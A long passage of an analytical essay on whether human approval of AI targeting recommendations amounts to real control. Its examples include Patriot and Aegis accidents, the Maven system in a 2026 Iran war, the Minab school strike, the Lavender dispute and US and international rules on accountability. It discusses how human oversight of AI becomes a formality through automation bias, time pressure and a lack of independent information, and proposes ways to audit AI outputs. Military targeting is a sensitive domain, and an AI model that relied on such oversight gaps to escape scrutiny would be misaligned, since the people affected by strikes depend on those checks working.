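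Communication failures also contributed. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. On the Vincennes, so many people used the internal voice circuit that it was hard to get information across. The radio warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so even a pilot who heard them might not have known to respond.

*Machine Failing* argues that the deeper cause is often the way armed forces buy software. Developers fix the design early, and operators test it only when changes have become expensive. Its clearest example is another Patriot failure, which let a missile through to a barracks in Saudi Arabia in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. Patriot's timing became less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but they did not consider it urgent because they did not expect crews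 to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Regular contact with crews could have corrected that assumption.

This is a strong explanation for 1991, when people knew both the fault and the remedy. It is weaker for the F/A-18's loss, because the ghost track that led to it would have been hard to foresee. *Machine Failing* accepts that this accident fits a rival theory that complicated, fast-moving systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody can anticipate. Other Aegis crews also used similar displays without shooting down an airliner, and because the study concentrates on accidents, it cannot show how often software developed in the same way works safely.

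Investigations can make operators look more responsible than they were, because investigators tend to start with the people who were present. According to *Machine Failing*, the 153-page Fogarty report mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, the company that developed Aegis. The Navy also had a reputation to protect, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the investigation would damage Aegis, until leaked findings put the blame on the crew.

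The Army's later review of Patriot began as a study of whether operators were alert enough, but Hawley and his colleagues ended up tracing the crews' mistakes to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Whether any of these people should answer for an accident is a legal question, but engineers need to know about those earlier decisions to prevent the next one. A similar review of the drone boat accident would have to start with what was on the dock operator's screen and how many steps it took to release the lock. Neither public account includes these details.

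## When does an operator's approval amount to control?

The dock operator in California released a lock by accident. An operator who deliberately approves a strike may have little more influence over the result if they get only a recommendation, a button and a few seconds. Armed forces often say that such a person is "in the loop", but that term does not describe what the person can notice or change.

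A stronger standard is usually called meaningful human control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, credit the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. They note that the term still has no agreed definition and that the United States has criticized it as subjective and ambiguous. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The process behind a decision must respond to reasons for and against the act, and the person must own that process.

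The first condition can be tested by asking whether a strong reason against the strike would have changed the decision. A unit could do this by putting recommendations it knows to be wrong into a practice queue. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If one group of reviewers approves 98% of both the good and the wrong recommendations, 90% of the approved list is right, the same share as before the review. If a second group approves 95% of the good ones and 20% of the wrong ones, it passes 855 good and 20 wrong, so almost 98% of its approved list is right. Only the second group's review improved the list, even though both groups approved hundreds of recommendations.

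### Five conditions

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that people can intervene only if they understand when action is needed, have the power to take it, and get enough time and resources from their organization. An operator who approves targets therefore needs five things, and can be powerless if any one is missing: enough time, independent information, an understanding of the system's limits, authority to refuse, and a working means to stop the attack.

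Without enough time, an operator can read the system's label for a target but not examine the evidence for it. The time needed depends on the target. Checking a tank that is firing from an open field may take a few seconds, while checking a building in a town may require someone to compare photographs from different years. The pilot of a small attack drone may have only 14 seconds after locking on, so most of the checking has to happen before then.

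Information is independent if it could be right when the recommendation is wrong. Suppose 1 in 100 records in a target database is out of date, and three reviewers each check a recommendation against that database. All three will confirm the outdated record, so the error rate stays at 1 in 100 however carefully they read. If one of them checks a new photograph instead and catches 80% of the outdated records, the rate falls to 1 in 500.

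Operators who do not know the system's limits cannot tell which recommendations need more of their time. Maven, the American targeting software, identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The current version is probably better, but a reviewer most needs to know how much accuracy differs between good and bad conditions. Someone who knew only the overall figure would expect the software to be right in fog about twice as often as it was.

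Tests of the software alone do not show how people will use it. *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law site Opinio Juris, points out that standard tests reveal little about over-reliance under stress or the gradual loss of operators' skills. It adds that developers tune many large language models to keep users engaged, which can encourage people to defer to the output. Just Security warns that operators who keep deferring may lose the expertise and confidence to criticize a recommendation, leaving human oversight as a formality.

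Reviewers must be able to refuse a target in practice as well as on paper. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation to a senior officer, a tired reviewer will reject only the most obvious mistakes. Measuring a unit's success by the number of targets it approves creates similar pressure to approve. Reviewers also need the authority to delay a decision, because a reviewer with doubts often has no proof that the target is wrong and needs another photograph.

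The operator must also be able to stop the attack if new information arrives. Operators cannot do this once a small attack drone has lost its radio link, and the captain towing the Navy's drone boat could not take control of it either. In such cases the last useful decision comes before launch or lock-on, and the unit should plan its checks around that decision.

Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to prevent it. This may be worse than having no reviewer, because commanders who believe someone is checking have less reason to add other safeguards.

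### Ten reviewers and 1,000 recommendations

An invented example shows how the first condition can fail. A headquarters keeps ten reviewers on duty around the clock, which gives it 240 hours of review a day. Its software produces 1,000 recommendations a day, so the reviewers have an average of 14.4 minutes for each. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can check only 480 recommendations a day, and the other 520 do not get a proper check.

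The outcome depends more on what happens to those 520 than on how careful the reviewers are. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a full check catches 90% of the errors, and a hurried 14.4-minute check catches half. The table leaves out good recommendations that reviewers reject by mistake.

| What the headquarters does | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|
| Checks 480 properly and approves the rest unchecked | 57 |
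| Gives all 1,000 a hurried check | 50 |
| Checks 480 properly and holds the rest | 5 |
| Puts 21 reviewers on duty and checks all 1,000 properly | 10 |

If the headquarters holds the recommendations that no one has checked, it loses half its possible strikes, some of which may be urgent. Keeping 21 reviewers on duty avoids that loss, but it takes at least 63 people working eight-hour shifts, and more to cover days off. A commander under pressure to attack therefore has a reason to prefer the top two rows of the table, and in both of them a person has approved every target.

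The average also understates the workload in the busiest hours. Ten reviewers together can do 20 full checks an hour. If the software produces 200 recommendations in the first hour of a war, checking them all will take ten hours.

A headquarters that can check only 480 recommendations has to choose which ones. It would be safer to start with those that could kill the most civilians if they were wrong than to skip those with the highest confidence scores. Skipping the high-scoring ones would let through every error among them.

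The headquarters could also have a separate team check 50 randomly chosen recommendations a day. This would take 25 hours, about a tenth of the total. If errors in the sample rose from the usual five to 15, the team would know something had changed and could warn everyone or switch the software off. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. It can reveal patterns that no reviewer would see by checking one recommendation at a time.

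### Maven in the Iran war

The largest known test of such a process came in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System extensively, according to Kahn and colleagues. They write that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that AI decision support was a key reason American forces could attack thousands of targets in a short time.

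Maven, which the 18th Airborne Corps helped develop, can identify possible targets and move them into a queue for leaders to consider. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed this in a demonstration described by KTVZ, and said that staff had previously moved these detections by hand across eight or nine systems. Staff can also plan a strike within Maven by clicking and dragging, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Anthropic's language model, Claude, works with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers, but does not directly create targets, The New York Times (2026) reported.

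Staff reviewed the software's output, planned the strikes and submitted them to a commander. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that American doctrine makes military commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike a target and for distinguishing military objects from civilian ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that AI helped staff sift large amounts of data in seconds, but promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

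Cooper's statement establishes who approved the strikes, but not how well those people could judge the targets. To assess that, the public would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, what they could consult besides Maven, and how often they rejected one. Central Command has not published this information. Some of the time saved had clearly been wasted, since copying a detection from one system to another does not improve a decision. But each person who handled a detection also had a chance to notice something odd about it, and a faster process has to provide that chance in some other way.

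### The strike on the Minab school

On February 28, the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab with two cruise missiles, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission. The mission reported that the strike killed 157 people, 123 of them children (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers.

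Just Security explains that the school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and that those buildings were a lawful military target. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound next door. A stray missile is therefore unlikely, and somebody had probably approved the school itself as a target.

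A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and suggested that outdated targeting data may have been the cause, according to Washington Post reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had once been part of the military site. Satellite pictures showed that it had since gained new walls and a separate entrance, and public information identified it as a school. But Semafor notes that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old and new pictures, would have had little reason to doubt the target.

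AI's part in the strike is much less clear. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to ordinary human error. Semafor's sources also blamed people. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed AI had helped with the targeting and that a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the investigation.

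As of October 23, the Pentagon had not published that investigation. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the officer in charge submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has held it since. American forces are known to have used Maven widely in the campaign, but no published official finding shows whether software recommended the school or influenced the person who approved it.

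In some other cases, it may never be possible to tell whether an operator's approval amounted to control. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, the Department of War was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. An armed force that does not record which recommendations came from software cannot learn whether its reviewers catch the software's mistakes.

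The human checks failed at Minab, whatever part AI played. Three sources told CNN that staff, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The warnings were built into the platform staff used to develop targets. If this account is right, staff had been warned that the information was unreliable, and better training in how AI fails would not have helped much. A rule that blocked approval until somebody had looked at a recent picture might have helped.

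More review time alone would have achieved little. A reviewer could have spent the full 30 minutes reading an outdated record and approved the school as a target with more confidence. The review lacked independent information, or a reviewer willing to get it.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). Some targeting experts also favor automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. Three members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill in July that would instead require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

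The bill addresses a real weakness, but whether a source uses AI matters less than whether it can contradict the recommendation. At Minab, a non-AI source such as an old military database would have confirmed the mistake. Software that compared this year's satellite image with one from ten years ago could have exposed it.

### Lavender

The dispute about Lavender, an Israeli system used during the war in Gaza, is about how long officers spent reviewing each target. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as software that marked people as suspected militants, as many as 37,000 of them early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mainly to make sure the person was a man. According to the investigation,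 the officers knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

If this is accurate, the approvals were too quick, and the check itself could catch few of the likely errors. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 are women. Checking each person's sex removes the five women but leaves 95 wrongly marked men among the remaining 995 people, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

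The Israeli military denied the account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

In a later account, Kahn and colleagues also dispute the report that approvals lasted seconds. Citing 2024 reporting by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they conclude that it was "likely incorrect" and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were prepared to accept. This gives reason to doubt the report but does not refute it, because they make the point in a footnote and leave the wider controversy aside.

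The two accounts also conflict less than they appear to. Commanders may have set the required level of confidence, and some officers may then have approved names quickly because they thought the real decision had already been made. Practice could have varied between units and from month to month. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show how long the examination took.

If commanders made the main decision by setting a confidence level, people had some control, but not over each strike. Suppose the system marks 5,000 people at a strict setting, 5% of them wrongly, and 20,000 at a looser one, 15% of them wrongly. The looser setting marks 2,750 more people by mistake, and the commander chooses it once, without seeing any of their names. After that, only a reviewer who looks at each person could find those mistakes.

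The Israeli military's computer records could settle much of the argument, if they show when an analyst opened each recommendation and when they approved it. Until the military or an independent investigator publishes such evidence, the 20-second figure should count as a serious allegation from a participant rather than an established average.

### The September 2026 hearing

American lawmakers considered the question at a September 16 hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists staff of Amnesty International USA and Human Rights Watch and three researchers among the witnesses. The hearing's record includes Abraham's article on Lavender.

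Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (reported in Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation. She also doubted that someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could spot a wrong recommendation fast enough to intervene, a problem that grows with the number of systems supervised. She said that AI has cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

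This concern extends beyond weapons that choose their own targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people can exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, but a weapon can satisfy that wording even when software has already shaped that judgment. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes a similar point about AI that helps armed forces choose targets, decide how much force to use and assess likely civilian harm.

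Military leaders have made the opposing case. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favors AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguished between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. That distinction is more useful for deciding which systems to allow than for judging an approval, because software that officially only supports a decision controls it in practice if the operator always agrees.

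The best argument for faster analysis is that it can leave people more time to judge. Suppose staff have an hour for each target, of which they spend 45 minutes gathering pictures and reports and 15 minutes deciding. If software does the gathering in five minutes, they have 55 minutes to decide. Just Security accepts that such capabilities could help reduce civilian harm, but warns that they also compress the time for review.

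Both outcomes are possible because a commander can use the saved time in different ways. With the same software, the staff could handle three targets an hour and keep their 15 minutes to judge each one, or handle six and have only five minutes for each. The Pentagon's stated aims favor speed. Its 2023 AI strategy called for "fast, precise and resilient kill chains", and its 2026 strategy calls for redesigning military work around AI. The thousands of targets attacked in Iran suggest that much of the saved time was used to strike more targets. A commander who wanted to preserve time for judgment would have to set a minimum review time and accept fewer strikes.

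Supporters of AI can also point out that unaided soldiers misidentify targets. Going by the 2024 figures, human analysts were wrong about one object in six. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. The platoon was 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave the order to fire, but his men engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

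Ramos thinks AI that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean. His example is a fair objection to treating human judgment as the safe alternative to AI, but it does not show that a person who approves AI recommendations would do better. Whether they would depends on the same conditions as before.

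Ramos had the authority to refuse, and he could have waited or ordered a ceasefire. His three sources agreed, but they may not have been independent, since men who have just heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to see an enemy in any movement. Software could have helped by checking the reported position against the known positions of the other platoons, but labelling the same movement as enemy with high confidence would only have given him a fourth reason to fire.

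## What do the rules require of operators, and who answers for errors?

Operators depend on their armed force to give them time, independent information and the authority to refuse. Under several official texts, armed forces should train operators and give them usable controls, but none of these texts sets a test that an operator must pass. It is often unclear who is responsible when an operator approves the wrong target.

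### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) binds everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests or uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. When these weapons use force, the people who command and operate them must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security. For example, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves less time for judgment than a drone over a town. But the vagueness makes it hard to prove that anyone broke the rule.

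The Directive permits weapons that select and engage targets by themselves if senior officials approve them, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the Directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", a phrase that does not appear in the Directive.

The rules on controls are more specific. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will. It must also report the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A Patriot display built to this standard might have reminded the tactical director in 2003 that a "ready" launcher would fire.

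Each service must certify that its operators have been trained in the system's capabilities and tactics. It must review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. However, the certificate shows only that the training took place. The Directive sets no pass mark, minimum number of hours or acceptable rate of mistakes for operators. It does require the Pentagon's research office to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the machine.

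Testing must be realistic and include opponents who adapt. If developers change the software after the main operational test, further tests must check that critical safety features still work. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else stop the attack or get more input from the operator. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot get that input, so its software would have to stop the attack.

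Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. Most of the armed drones described so far do not need this review, but the rules on training, controls and testing still apply to them. A unit that modified such a drone to choose its own targets would generally need the senior approval first. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

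### The revision due in September

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year after that. No new version appears to have become public by December 5, so the 2023 wording is still the best guide to an operator's duties. The Pentagon could have issued a restricted version, and the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

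The memorandum gives some idea of what a new version might contain. It requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. This would help operators, but the definition does not specify who must have that ability or how quickly it must work. The memorandum also ordered a national security AI curriculum within 120 days, covering the capabilities and limitations of current AI. If such a curriculum reached drone schools, it could teach students about false labels, a subject that public accounts of the schools' courses do not mention.

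The memorandum's accountability clause makes commanders and agency heads answerable for obligations on free speech, bias, surveillance and civil liberties, but does not mention mistaken strikes.

Opinions differ on how much the revision matters. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, whose job in 2022 was to update the Directive and who later co-wrote the West Point study, was less worried. He expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but thinks it would help if Congress wrote into law the human role in decisions to use force.

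### What the Senate bill would add

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed doing so in its version of the annual defense bill. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's text repeats the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then lists what a system must offer:

- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system;
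- a way to intervene in an attack or end it;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

After an accident, investigators could see from the records what the software recommended and why. The bill would also create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. For example, if one crew noticed at the last moment that a supposed tank was a harvester, other crews could learn from it.

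Some of these requirements would be hard to apply to a small attack drone that has lost its link to the operator. The Pentagon would have to decide whether an automatic rule for breaking off an attack was good enough, or whether the operator's last chance to intervene could come earlier.

The committee also wants the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Liang points out that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A much smaller office probably could not do this work thoroughly.

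Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes a proposed ban on using AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The proposal would not ban autonomous weapons, despite the headline. Liang reports that the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's use of them, and NOTUS notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve.

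The proposal may still apply more broadly than the Directive. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said it would require some kind of governance for AI that helps plan strikes, such as the software used in the Iran war. Staff who never steer a weapon would then come under similar rules.

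None of this was law as of December 5. The committee sent *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to the full Senate on June 15. The House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On military AI, the House committee's text would mainly require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the Directive.

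In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's, not with one passed by the full Senate. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong rules in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. On December 3, the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) described the bill's contents as still under discussion. Just Security considered it increasingly likely that the bill would include substantive measures on military AI, but the Senate's list could shrink before the bill became law.

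### International texts and Britain's rules

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative, has the clearest international clause on training. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. They agree that people who use military AI or approve its use, including commanders, should have enough training to understand its capabilities and limitations, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias. But the Declaration is a political promise, so no court can enforce it.

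Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. A group of government experts agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit such weapons' targets, duration and area of operation, and give human operators appropriate training and instructions. The draft text the group was negotiating in 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This wording combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with the "control" that many other countries want.

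The group's mandate ran to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. Even a new protocol adopted there could not yet bind operators, because a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states formally accept it. In July, Just Security attributed the slow progress partly to disagreement over how to define these weapons.

Britain's equivalent of the American Directive is the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). It has a wider scope, covering military AI in general, including decision support and unarmed robots as well as weapons. It requires people who work with an AI system to have an appropriate understanding of it and its outputs, and makes named senior officers responsible for ensuring that their organizations follow the policy. It binds the ministry and the armed forces as internal policy, not as an act of Parliament.

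| Text | Status on December 5, 2026 | What it asks for operators | Measurable standard of competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Department of Defense | Certified training, understandable controls | None |
| US Senate defense bill | Proposal | Means to supervise, intervene and take manual control | None reported |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Training on capabilities, limitations and automation bias | None |
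| UN experts' draft text | Not binding | Human judgment and control suited to the context | None |
| Britain's JSP 936 | Binding inside the Ministry of Defence | Appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs | None |

Armed forces measure other skills. An American soldier has to hit at least 23 of 40 targets to qualify with a rifle. A similar test for drone operators might show 40 labeled video clips, some labeled wrongly, and set minimum scores for rejecting the wrong labels and accepting the right ones. The right minimums would be debatable and depend on the weapon. But without any score, two armies can both call their training "appropriate" even when one teaches far more than the other.

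The general law of war also applies, whatever software an armed force uses. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has not joined the 1977 protocol that spells out this duty, but accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, so an operator with 30 seconds to decide has a lighter duty than a planner with a week. Whoever sets the time operators have therefore bears a large share of the responsibility.

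### One wrongful strike

Suppose a brigade uses armed drones whose software labels vehicles. On a snowy evening, the software marks a long vehicle as "rocket launcher, 93%". The operator sees a blurred shape with something raised on top and approves the strike within 30 seconds, as his orders require. The vehicle is a fire engine with a ladder, and the strike kills six people.

Investigators find that the company had tested the software in snow, where 30% of its "rocket launcher" labels were wrong. The company gave the figure to the defense ministry, which approved the drone for winter use without telling the brigade. The brigade's commander did not know the figure, but his crews had reported two false launcher labels that month. He kept the 30-second limit because real launchers drive away quickly.

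| Person or body | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The label, the score and a blurred picture | Asked for a second look, at the risk of breaking the time limit |
| Commander | Two false labels in a month | Required a thermal image in snow, or lengthened the limit |
| Developer | The 30% error rate, but not the brigade's orders | Made the software display "unreliable in snow" |
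| State | The error rate and the plan to use the drone in winter | Passed on the figure, restricted winter use, or paid for better training |

The ministry was furthest from the strike but best able to foresee errors. If crews accept 40 launcher labels in snow over the winter, about 12 strikes will hit something else. The chance that all 40 labels are correct is 0.7⁴⁰, less than one in a million. The ministry could therefore be almost certain that somebody would attack a wrong target, although it could not know who, where or when. The operator had only a single picture and could not know that a label marked 93% was wrong 30% of the time.

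### Individual and command responsibility

Criminal law focuses on what individuals knew and intended. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, and an honest mistake about the facts can be a defense. The operator believed he was attacking a rocket launcher, so a court would almost certainly acquit him. It could convict him if he had seen firefighters on the thermal camera and approved the strike anyway.

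Military law can also punish carelessness, for example as dereliction of duty. The accused is usually compared with a reasonably careful person in the same position. If the army never taught operators about snow and ordered them to decide in 30 seconds, it would be hard to show that this operator was careless.

A case without AI shows how this works. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its personnel but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, who then led Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because the crew had not known that the building was a hospital. Human rights groups objected that recklessness should have been enough.

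Courts have not settled whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it, while the general rule of the International Criminal Court (ICC) requires intent and knowledge. This matters for AI because an operator who approves the system's labels without looking at the picture may not intend to hit civilians but is knowingly taking a risk.

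Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by people under their effective control. Under the ICC's statute, they are liable only if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is hard to apply to the fire engine case because the operator's honest mistake was not a crime and a drone cannot commit one.

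The commander could still be directly responsible for his own order. He knew of two false labels and kept the 30-second limit, so a military court might ask whether that was negligent. A third and fourth report would make his position worse. The case of the swarm that hunts for scattered tanks is harder, because he may have approved one target while the drones attacked another. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether command responsibility would apply to him if the swarm broke the law.

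### States and companies

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. It answers for the acts of its armed forces and owes reparation if they break international law. In the example, a tribunal could find that the state failed to take feasible precautions because it sent out a drone with a known fault and told nobody. If the state had taken every feasible precaution and the strike had still been a mistake, it might not have broken international law, and the victims' families might have no legal claim.

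Even a strong claim can be hard to enforce, as the families of those killed by USS Vincennes found. Some sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because American law protects the government from suits over combat. The court extended this protection to the companies. In 1996 the United States settled a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, paying $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability.

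American law also generally protects a military supplier from liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers that the government did not know about. The test report on snow would therefore help the developer in court and count against the state. If the developer had hidden the report, its position would be much weaker, although the rule on combat might still protect it from the families' claims.

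### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the 2024 study of cadets' attitudes, argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody might be responsible for some deaths caused by autonomous weapons. He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and the more independently it acts, the less they can predict its choices. The commander did not choose the target, so Sparrow thought it unfair to blame him for it. Punishing the machine would make no sense because it cannot suffer. Since Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

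Sparrow was writing about machines much more independent than today's drones, and in the example an operator did approve the strike. But a similar problem arises when several people each contribute a little and none does anything bad enough to deserve all the blame.

One reply is to divide the responsibility. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) argues that developers and commanders share it because they set the limits within which the machine acts. This argument fits the fire engine case well. The ministry's silence and the commander's time limit were human decisions, and the software's role in the deaths does not remove the blame for either. Dividing responsibility is harder in practice if each share is too small to punish.

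Another option is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that a sufficiently senior person could volunteer to answer for an autonomous weapon's actions. A general who had signed such a promise would have a strong reason to ask how the weapon performs in snow. But while the promise can settle who resigns after an error, it cannot make that person guilty of something they could not have foreseen.

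Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller give the most practical reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). People accept that well-built bridges occasionally fail, and do not always blame someone when one does. Similarly, a death may be nobody's fault if the weapon met a fair standard of reliability, but if it fell short, the people who built, approved or used it are to blame. Software that is wrong about 30% of launchers in snow would fail any sensible standard for approving strikes on its evidence alone. But the argument works only if someone has set a standard, and the texts above set none for the operator's part of the work.

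### The moral crumple zone

Sparrow feared that nobody would be responsible, while the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that people would blame the wrong person. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots suddenly had to take over when the autopilot disconnected.

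The Pentagon's public position makes this outcome possible. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Software cannot be responsible for anything, but the statement leaves out the people who wrote, tested and bought the software. Investigators who followed the statement literally would start with the 30 seconds the operator had and might never examine the test report.

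Operators can deserve some of the blame even where Elish's idea applies, as a safety driver did in a 2018 crash. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver was looking away from the road. American accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. They later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

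Investigators can also expose a crumple zone by asking, as with the Patriot and Vincennes crews, whether another trained person would have done the same. If the unit had kept the video of the fire engine, investigators could show it to other operators with the same label and time limit. If nine out of ten refused the strike, the operator who approved it would need to explain why.

### May a developer limit military use?

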